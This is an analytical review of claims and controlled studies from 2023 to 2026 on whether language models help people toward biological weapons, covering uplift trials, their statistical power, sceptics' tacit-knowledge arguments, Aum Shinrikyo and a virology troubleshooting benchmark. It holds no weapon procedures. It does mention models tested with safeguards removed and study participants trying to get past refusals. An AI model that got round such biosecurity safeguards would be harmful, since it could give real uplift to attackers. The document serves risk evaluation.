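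The commission's paper also makes two longer-term claims. It says that altering a virus takes extensive hands-on training "that cannot be provided by an LLM", without the qualifier "at this time". Trials in real laboratories can test at least part of this claim. The paper also calls a future in which chatbots help amateurs operate biological design tools "still far from a reality", while noting that one company had already announced such an interface for its own staff. By early 2026 AI agents could operate biological tools from plain-language requests, so this judgement has held up poorly if "far" meant more than a couple of years.

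### The forecasts compared

Broken into their parts, the claims differ most in whether they have a deadline and a stated baseline.

| Claim | Who is helped | Task | Baseline | Deadline | Condition | What would make it true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, March and April 2023 | Not stated | Designing worse pathogens; making "very capable" biological weapons | None | None | None | Too vague to score |
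| Sandbrink, June 2023 | Mainly non-experts, for language models | Learning, planning and laboratory work | Internet search, for future studies | None | No safeguards | True if controlled studies find lower barriers; without a date, never false |
| Amodei, July 2023 | A wider range of actors | Filling in every missing step towards a large-scale biological attack | Google and textbooks | July 2025 to July 2026 | No appropriate safeguards | True if unprotected models reliably supply every step; false if important gaps remain |
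| Anthropic, July 2023 | A bad actor | Misusing biology faster, or doing otherwise impossible tasks | Internet access alone | July 2025 to July 2026 | No mitigations | True if the gain is no longer small; false if it is |
| UK government, October 2023 | Terrorists | Sophisticated physical attacks | None | 2025 | None | True if supply chains still hinder attackers; false if AI removes that obstacle |
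| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | Malicious users of open models | Acquiring pandemic agents | None | None | Developers release the weights of more capable models | True once an open model gives this ability; without a date, never false |
| NSCEB, January 2024 | Amateurs and experts | Creating a bioweapon | The internet | None: describes January 2024 | None | False if models of that time gave significant uplift; later models are irrelevant |
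| Chaudhry and Klein for the Future of Life Institute, February 2024 | "A much larger set of individuals" | Reaching hazardous information | None | None: describes the present | None | Partly testable against a search engine, but "much larger" has no measure |
| Experts in Axios, August 2024 | Not stated | Creating a bioweapon | Not stated | None: describes August 2024 | None | False if models of that time raised the risk; later models are irrelevant |
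| Anthropic, October 2024 | Not stated | "Real risks" in cyber and CBRN | Existing software and internet tools, for current uplift | Same window as in 2023 | Not restated | Too vague to score without a definition of "real risks" |

All the claims with deadlines come from Anthropic or the British government. None of the sceptics quoted here wrote that language models would still give no significant help in 2026, so they took less risk of being wrong than Amodei did and can't be credited with that prediction. Gopal and colleagues also took little risk, because nothing that happens by a given year can prove them wrong.

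### How to score the testimony

Amodei spoke on 25 July 2023, so his written range of two to three years runs from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. The years named at the end of the hearing would extend it to 31 December 2026, but the written range is fairer because it was the considered version. The forecast was about the systems that would exist by then, so a study published later still counts if it tests a model from that period. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, so it tests the two-year end of the forecast, not the three-year end.

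Because of this condition, the forecast should be tested on a model without safeguards, either a version that the developer keeps for internal tests or one with open weights. In 2025 leading developers put extra safeguards on their new models, so the "guardrails and mitigations" that Amodei asked for were at least partly in place. If one of these models refuses to help an attacker, that does not show that the forecast was wrong. Amodei had also warned that bad actors might steal a model, build their own or repurpose an open one, so good behaviour by Anthropic alone would not remove the danger.

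Amodei's testimony most directly predicted the first of the four things that a forecast of uplift can mean, that models would have the relevant knowledge. He forecast that AI would supply all the "missing pieces" of specialised knowledge. He inferred, more tentatively, that this "could" greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for an attack, which is closest to a forecast about performance in a laboratory. That capability presumably includes better planning, though he did not treat planning separately. He called the risk a grave threat to national security but did not forecast that an attack would happen or estimate how much likelier one would become. The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack by July 2026 therefore does not by itself refute his testimony.

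A fair assessment scores the forecast separately on knowledge and ability. On knowledge, it succeeds if experts find that a model from the forecast period, without safeguards, can reliably supply every step they had identified as difficult in 2023. A high score on a general biology test is not enough, because the claim was about "all" the pieces and a model might fail on the few that matter most. On ability, the forecast succeeds if people without prior expertise can complete harmless equivalents of the whole process much more often with such a model than with Google and textbooks. Improvement in written plans, or on one laboratory technique, would partly support it.

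Neither mark shows whether Amodei was right to say "a substantial risk". If he meant a 30 per cent chance, the warning would have been well judged even though the models would fall short 70 per cent of the time. The word "likely", which he used when speaking, is firmer. It would mean 55 to 75 per cent on the British scale, but he never adopted that scale and was speaking off the cuff.

The forecast is also hard to check because Anthropic described its findings to the Senate only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings on the rest. That was sensible, since a public list of the hardest steps in making a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. But only the company and the people it briefed can check the forecast against the original list, and everyone else has to rely on substitutes for that list.

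## The first uplift studies, 2023–2024

When Amodei testified, researchers had barely begun to measure how much chatbots helped people. The month before, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) had described a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four and tried to get GPT-4 and other chatbots to walk them through obtaining a virus that could cause a pandemic. None had a technical background in the life sciences, and anyone with graduate training in science did not take part.

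The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory protocols, and gave advice on getting materials and expert help. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

The exercise can't support such a strong conclusion. No group worked without a chatbot, nobody scored the results, and the paper relies on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear which findings came from the chatbots. They didn't have time to go through a protocol with a chatbot, let alone try one in a laboratory. The chatbots also left out an important requirement for one virus, an error that a non-scientist could hardly have noticed.

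Soice and colleagues called their work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to how little is publicly known about which viruses would cause one. The exercise showed that chatbots in mid-2023 would usually discuss the subject with amateurs.

### Comparing models with the internet

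Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND added the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The 45 participants were all researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The participants worked in teams of three, and each team played a group of attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack.

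The main comparison involved 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The teams were not novices, and RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models.

Four biology experts scored every plan for biological feasibility, and four security experts scored it for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). An attack needs both parts to work, so Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which penalises lopsided plans. For example, a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with scores of 3 and 3 gets 3.

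Teams with a model scored slightly worse on average (3.30) than teams with only the internet (3.52). The difference was not statistically significant. Its *p-value* was 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. No team, with or without a model, wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

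Three extra teams, all with models, suggest that the people on a team mattered more than the software. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third was highly experienced with language models and got the best score of all, 5.24. Its members owed this mostly to careful reading of the scientific literature. (They also worked to a later schedule and skipped the scorers' formal discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.)

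One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The study tested models with their safeguards on, whereas Amodei's forecast was about models without them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, came closer to testing that condition. OpenAI recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The students were more educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version.

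Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn the whole process for any one weapon. A virologist from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores.

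With GPT-4, accuracy scores were on average 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students, though OpenAI suspected that this might only reflect how much chatbots write. People with GPT-4 were no faster, and they found the tasks about as difficult as people without it did. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

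GPT-4 may have helped the experts more than the students because the experts had the version without refusals, while some of the students spent a good deal of time trying to get answers out of theirs. By one count, about 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'.

Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 separated the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards more cleanly. *Model Card Claude 3* reports that one group answered harmful biological questions using the model without safeguards, another used it with safeguards, and a control group had only internet search. The group without safeguards was faster than the control group, and Anthropic believed it also showed "a minor uplift in accuracy". The group with safeguards did no better than the control group on either measure.

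This is a good design, but Anthropic did not report how many people took part, what they scored, or whether it tested the differences for significance. It reported only that the result had not crossed its threshold for closer review, which was an increase in accuracy of more than 25 per cent over using Google alone, for people below expert level. The threshold is ambiguous because the increase could be relative or in percentage points. If people with Google answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, the threshold would be 50 per cent on the first reading and 65 per cent on the second.

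Meta used a design closer to RAND's to test Llama 3, whose weights it released to the public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six-hour exercises in which pairs of people planned a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. Each pair had either the internet alone or the internet and a model that could search the web, draw on hundreds of scientific papers and run code. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk of releasing the model to be low. This is one of the few early results to cover chemical weapons.

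### Why "not significant" differs from "no effect"

A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the study was too small to detect one. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real.

An invented example shows how low this probability can be. Suppose 25 people use a chatbot and 25 do not, and experts score their answers on a ten-point scale. Within each group the scores have a standard deviation of 2, so roughly two thirds fall within 2 points of the group's average. One group will probably contain slightly more capable people by chance, so the two averages will differ even if the chatbot is useless. This chance difference is typically 2 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.57 points.

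A measured gap has to be about 1.1 points to count as statistically significant. If the chatbot really adds 1.1 points, the study will miss the gain about half the time, because chance will push the measured gap below that threshold. To detect the gain four times out of five, the usual standard for adequate power, the study needs a true gain of about 1.6 points. If the true gain were 0.88 points, the figure OpenAI measured for its experts, a study like this would miss it about two times out of three. Detecting it reliably would take about 80 people in each group.

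OpenAI's groups were the same size as those in the example, and the company acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. RAND had even fewer units to compare, because the scorers graded teams rather than individuals. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both estimates are slightly optimistic. Their published statistics imply that a measured gap of 1.0 point would only just have been significant, so the study would have missed a true gain of that size about half the time. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting 0.22 points would take about 16 times as many teams.

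The same statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. It is therefore very unlikely that the models could raise a typical plan from 3.5 to 7, the score that the scorers called satisfactory. But they may have raised it to about 4.3, or made it noticeably worse.

Some published conclusions were firmer than this. Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023, but also that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". A comparison of 12 plans supports the second statement much better than the first. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND had overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk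 of a biological attack by a non-state actor, because the study had examined only planning.

In a later review, Peppin and colleagues similarly went further than these studies supported when they concluded that the information in current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, though they also argued that information is only one part of what an attacker needs. Their summary table lists every study with an internet comparison as finding a "non-significant increase in risk", but RAND had found a slight decrease, and Anthropic had not reported whether its increase was significant.

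Evaluators now have better guidance on this point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain what an uplift study does and does not have the power to show, especially when the sample is small. But some studies still use small samples. In November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial with ten people in each group, nearly all of whom scored zero.

### The dispute over OpenAI's test

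Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had analysed its data wrongly and so underreported the danger. His argument was about a statistical adjustment called the Bonferroni correction.

If a researcher makes 20 comparisons and there are no real differences, about one comparison will still look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.005. This reduces false alarms but also makes real differences harder to detect. In the invented example, correcting for ten comparisons would raise the smallest gain the study can reliably detect from about 1.6 points to about 2.1.

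OpenAI made separate comparisons for each measure, task and group of participants, and corrected for multiple comparisons. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

Marcus thought the footnote described the right test. In his view, the correction is for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and OpenAI had an obvious one, that people with a language model would be more accurate. He is largely right. A single test of total accuracy, announced in advance, would have answered the main question with far more statistical power. But OpenAI did not report choosing such a test in advance, and researchers who pick their main measure after seeing the data can easily mistake chance for an effect. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement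 and make a gain easier to call significant. The uncorrected result is therefore suggestive, and the way to check it would have been a second study with one preregistered test, which Marcus called for.

Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to tossing five coins and getting tails every time, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the abler experts happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably lead on every task. Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. This fourfold difference involves only five people. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, the GPT-4 group would get at least four of the five high scorers by chance about one time in six.

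OpenAI and Marcus were closer on the purpose of a safety test. OpenAI designed its study as a possible "tripwire", and noted that standard methods are meant to prevent false positives, although missing a real danger could be much worse. Given that concern, its headline finding that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" is hard to defend. The study could detect only very large effects, so the true gain for experts may have been well above the measured 0.88 points, or close to zero. OpenAI also said it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous in practice, so even a precise measurement would have been hard to interpret.

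### Scoring text, and who did the scoring

In all the studies with a control group, researchers judged written plans or answers. They tested laboratory work only in later trials. The scores were also rough measures of knowledge. In OpenAI's system, a person who missed a preliminary step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same category, because those steps would fail too. Walsh noted that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 helped people only with the later steps, the scores might hardly have changed.

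RAND's scores had a different problem because teams interpreted their scenarios differently. One of the four teams in the control group, which had only the internet, spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and received the lowest score in the group. With so few teams, that score could make the models look noticeably more helpful than they were.

The studies were also not fully independent of one another, because Gryphon Scientific worked on at least two of them. It supplied 18 of RAND's participants and helped design and run the exercise, and two of the eight scorers were affiliated with the firm. It also wrote the tasks and scoring rules for OpenAI's study, trained the participants and graded their answers. Peppin and colleagues list Gryphon as the outside contractor for the Claude 3 trial too, though Anthropic's description does not mention the firm. Deloitte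 bought Gryphon in April 2024 and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), graded a later trial for Anthropic.

Few firms have the expertise for this work, and there is no sign that Gryphon did it badly. But if its specialists misjudged which steps are difficult, or what a good answer contains, the same mistake could affect several studies. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had designed and scored each one.

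OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also testing their own products. Walsh thought people would perceive a conflict of interest, but that non-profit and academic researchers might not have access to unreleased or modified models, such as the one OpenAI gave its experts. In early 2024, the choice was often between an independent study of a model with safeguards and a company's study of a model without them.

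### The models of 2023 and early 2024

The results are more consistent with the models of the time helping a little than a lot. The clearest signs of help came from models without safeguards, in OpenAI's expert group and Anthropic's trial, and both measured gains were modest. With safeguards on, as in the RAND study and OpenAI's student group, models showed little or no sign of helping. This pattern may be due to chance, since none of the studies was large and the tasks differed.

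The studies were too imprecise to show whether Anthropic or the NSCEB's staff had described these models' effect more accurately, and too early to test Amodei's forecast about the systems of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis, and Mouton and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models of summer 2023. They said they had not measured how far those models were from being useful, which left open whether the next generation would be useful or no language model ever would be.

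Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* shows that AI systems mostly scored below human experts on biology benchmarks in early 2023 but later clearly surpassed them. In 2025 RAND published a very different assessment by other researchers, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. It concluded from examples of newer models' answers that these models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey did not run a controlled trial, so their conclusion also needs testing, but RAND's 2024 result can't refute it because it concerns different models.

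## The objection that information is not the main barrier

The early studies mostly measured how well people could find information and turn it into a plan. Many sceptics think that even a large gain on such a test would add little risk, because instructions for most of the relevant techniques are already public and attackers fail mainly for lack of materials, equipment and practical skill. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues this from laboratory experience, saying that protocols have been published for decades but that biologists with years at the bench know how hard it is to make one work.

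The sceptics are right only if attackers could already get information they could use, and if models help with little else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a small group has an 80 per cent chance of finding the information it needs, a 5 per cent chance of then completing the laboratory work without the police noticing, and a 10 per cent chance of releasing the product effectively. Its overall chance of success is 0.4 per cent, and a model that guarantees it the information raises this only to 0.5 per cent. If the group had just a 10 per cent chance of working out the information by itself, the same model would raise its overall chance tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. If the model also doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, the overall chance would be 1 per cent.

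### What a claim of added risk has to show

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for judging whether a model with public weights adds to an existing danger. They adapted it from computer security, where analysts describe a threat and the defences against it before judging a new tool. They applied the framework to the paper by Gopal and colleagues on open models and pandemic agents.

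| Step | What an analysis should establish | Verdict on Gopal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Clear: untrained people could obtain and make pandemic pathogens |
| Existing risk | How great the danger is without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | What already limits the danger | Partial: covers scarce expertise and existing immunity, but not controls on buying materials |
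| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the internet or to closed models | Absent |
| Ease of defence | How well society could respond to the added risk | Absent: proposes legal liability and insurance, with no evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion takes for granted | Absent |

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven papers on different kinds of misuse, from scams to disinformation, and found six incomplete, so Gopal and colleagues' paper was not unusual. They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but is insufficient by itself to show that open models increase the risk to society. Using the same framework, they found that open models do add considerable risk in one area, fake sexual images of real people.

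Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims that there is a risk. That is a reasonable demand to make of a paper that argues for restricting open models, but a sceptic who claims that the added risk is small needs evidence too. They suggest in a footnote that information "might not be a major barrier" to biological attacks, but they cite one explainer for it, so by their own standard the suggestion is a hypothesis.

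### The case for studying the whole chain

Peppin and colleagues developed that hypothesis in December 2024. (Kapoor and Bommasani contributed to both papers, so the papers are not independent.) They argued that information is only an early part of the chain from intention to harm, and they knew of no empirical study linking better information from a language model to success at any later stage. They therefore wanted researchers to examine how models affect each stage, including access to materials, laboratories and specialised skills, and to focus on models built or adapted for biology rather than on all general-purpose ones.

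Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI remained "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that dismissing it would be "irresponsible". They quoted similar reasoning from OpenAI, whose report on its o1 models said that non-experts still needed "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". But by April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI thought its models were approaching the "high risk" level. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion covered only the models of 2024, and they had asked for continual reassessment.

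The whole-chain argument is right that information alone is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that attackers don't lack information. The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. The estimates do not show how far missing knowledge, rather than missing equipment, keeps that number low, which is what the two sides disagree about. The standard of proof is also a problem, because nobody can legally or ethically test the whole chain, and a government that waits for such a test will never get one. Epoch AI similarly argued that physical trials of any kind are hard to run reliably and regularly, and thought the sceptics' bar "possibly too high".

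Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the weapons scholar who thought in 2022 that regulating drug-design software was premature, makes the fullest sceptical case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new biological technology to let untrained people make weapons. Her main counterexample is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed it sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the staff there still could not produce it. The designers had to come and work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years, for a total of five.

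She explains this by where practical knowledge is held. Individuals hold some of it, and may not know that they do. Teams hold some that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits can also help people learn or prevent them from learning, and in secret programmes they usually prevent it. A chatbot could give a novice excellent instructions without supplying the practical knowledge or the habits that help people learn.

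The Soviet case is good evidence that a written protocol doesn't give people the skill to carry it out. It is less useful for judging a small group that wants to start an epidemic, because the factory was trying to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale, while a contagious agent spreads by itself. The staff also succeeded once they had experts to consult. Whether a model could do part of what those experts did is still unknown, and evidence about written protocols alone doesn't settle it.

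### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside any government. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton led the main study of its weapons work, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which included interviews with imprisoned cult members, some on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that study.

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It owned about two dozen properties there and had offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to mass violence after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. The cult was willing to spend millions more on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level,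 and another senior member was a medical doctor.

The cult's biological programme failed. In 1990 and again in 1993, members sprayed what they had made in and around Tokyo, but nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people.

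Sceptics point to Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, staff and time than a lone attacker but still failed to make a working biological weapon. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism, and that if it had, it would probably have failed to grow it, handle it safely or spread it. When Danzig presented the study, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, as reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

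People who worry about AI see a programme that needed advice. Sandbrink points out that Endo may have misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents, which a chatbot of 2023 readily explained. Endo also failed at a procedure for which he had relevant protocols, and Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded with tailored instructions and help when things went wrong. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, likewise argues that even someone with Endo's training lacked the expertise and resources in 1995, and that the bar is now much lower. (The essay wrongly calls Endo the cult's leader.)

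Each reading has some support in the record. Aum had money, buildings and equipment, so its failure is poor evidence that a lack of them is what usually stops attackers. Much of what it lacked was competence, which an adviser might supply. But it also chose not to order organisms from legitimate collections, apparently because the police might trace the purchase, and no chatbot would have removed that fear. It is also unclear whether the cult would have taken good advice, so it might have done badly even with AI. Bleek describes short attention spans and little patience for technical problems, and attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, which is why the case offers "both comfort and concern". A more patient group might have done better than Aum without AI.

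### Public information and usable information

The claim that the information is already public has weakened the most. Information can be public without an attacker knowing it, just as a library contains most of medicine but few people could use one to diagnose themselves. Sandbrink listed three things a language model can do that a search engine of the time could not: combine many sources, explain them at the reader's level, and mention things the reader did not know to ask about.

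In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes searching a free public database for a half-remembered protein. The search returned a page of codes and scores that meant little to the journalist, despite years of training in a related field. Claude could explain the terms, but doing anything with the result would still have taken an exhausting effort.

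Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the distinction. On Zhang's computer-based biology problems, novices with models did far better than novices with the internet. The two groups should have done about equally well if public information were all that mattered. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

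Amodei repeats his claim from his 2023 testimony that some of the necessary knowledge was never on Google. But even if every fact is online somewhere, the sceptics' claim is not a good reason to feel reassured.

Amodei also says that sceptics "retreated" from this claim to the objection that models could not help with the whole process of making a weapon. Some may have, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley published a book in 2014 on expertise and organisation as barriers to biological weapons, so sceptics did not invent the objection when the evidence about models changed.

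### Materials, equipment and skill

The sceptics are still right that a language model cannot supply a laboratory. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects physical work with pathogens to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that export controls block some purchases and also force a secret programme to buy mismatched equipment from many sellers. Making that equipment work together takes research that exposes gaps in the staff's knowledge.

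The material obstacles are shrinking, though mostly for reasons unrelated to language models. Anthropic points to cheaper synthetic DNA, standardised kits and easily available laboratory machines. Amodei cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Epoch AI notes that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Lack of equipment would not stop these people, so what they know matters more. As materials become easier to get, knowledge makes up more of the remaining barrier, and the sceptics' argument weakens even if models stop improving.

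Skill is harder to judge. Brent and McKelvey reject the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They argue that people can put the important steps into words, and they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011 without formal training. His success is weak evidence about biology, because making explosives is chemistry, and Danzig had already distinguished the two fields on this point. Bleek mentions that the man's manifesto also advocated biological weapons. There is no evidence that he obtained the organism he wrote about or could have produced it, but he may not have tried, so his case doesn't prove that tacit knowledge is required either.

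In a pilot experiment that Anthropic ran in 2024, eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, and Claude made no visible difference. If novices can manage such work from the internet, tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than sceptics think, but AI is also less necessary. However, the pilot was very small and the procedures were simple. In the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, hardly anyone in either group finished the core tasks, which suggests that skill does matter once the work becomes harder. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some techniques better than text.

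Sceptics also argue that a novice coached by AI cannot tell good advice from bad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that AI-written protocols can contain critical errors that only an expert would spot. This objection was strong when models made many mistakes, but it weakens as they make fewer, and evidence from 2025 suggests that the best models already give better practical advice than many specialists. She also points out that even perfect instructions need adjusting to the local equipment and conditions, and that someone needs the manual skill to carry them out. So AI advice has probably replaced some of the skill that people can put into words, but little of the skill that they can't.

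### Small probabilities and very large harms

Even if sceptics are right that models increase the chance of an attack only slightly, the added risk can be large. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its yearly probability by a tenth of a percentage point adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Sceptics sometimes overlook this and infer that the added risk is small because the added probability is small. Anthropic accepts that the danger is "low-probability/high-impact" and still considers it a priority.

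The arithmetic assumes that the probability has increased by a tenth of a point, though. If the increase is a hundred-thousandth of a point, the expected toll is a tenth of a death a year, and nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth. An argument that needs only a tiny probability and a vast harm can justify almost any precaution, so it works best for cheap ones. Amodei reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous biological answers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, which seems modest for protection against even a small chance of catastrophe. Heavy restrictions on research would need better evidence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that exaggerated threats already led to costly and ineffective biosecurity programmes after the attacks of September 2001.

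The sceptics' conclusion no longer follows from their premises, because attackers could not always use public information and models may help with some of the practical work. The conclusion could still be true, because the remaining obstacles may stop nearly everyone or because hardly anyone will try.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may have little interest in biological attacks, though he has rarely seen anyone raise it. Such attacks may infect the attacker, they don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and they take months of careful work, for which most such people lack the patience. Past predictions give this some support. In the years after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to a University of Maryland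 paper. They were wrong, but lack of ability held attackers back then, as well as lack of interest. Amodei fears that AI will give that ability to people who want to kill at random. They have usually lacked the skill to start an epidemic, while people with the skill have usually had careers and a lot to lose. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of users over several years.

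## From supplying facts to guiding laboratory work

By 2025 the argument was less about what chatbots could tell people than about how well they could help with experiments. According to *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, a question on an online prediction market, OpenAI took its early-2024 trial of GPT-4 to mean that the model might increase experts' "ability to access information about biological threats". In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, the company concentrates on a different obstacle. It hypothesises that one of the main barriers for novices is "learning wet-lab capabilities, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". (A wet lab is one where people handle real biological samples.)

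Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Protocols describe what should happen, and beginners mostly need help when something different happens, so a model that can troubleshoot does part of an experienced colleague's job. If the model can also read images, a beginner who doesn't know how to describe a puzzling result can photograph it instead. Coaching someone through a whole procedure takes both abilities over days or weeks, and the coach also has to notice mistakes the person hasn't mentioned. Written tests can cover troubleshooting and image reading fairly well, but researchers have to put people in a laboratory to test coaching.

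### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test of troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety. In April 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists they tested.

Virologists with doctorates or studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question has a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements about it. To get any credit, a person or model must select every true statement and no false one. In its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio counts 322 questions on the basic, tacit and visual knowledge that practical virology requires. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report*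 gives a lower total of 279 questions, 172 of which need an image.

The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent. The marking is severe, because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Suppose that a question has seven statements and that an expert judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. Someone who judged each statement correctly 92 per cent of the time would get about 56 per cent of such questions right, which is roughly what the best models now score. So a score two and a half times as high as the experts' needn't mean two and a half times as much knowledge of virology. In this simplified example, the models would be wrong about one statement in twelve and the experts about one in five, which is still a big difference to anyone relying on the advice.

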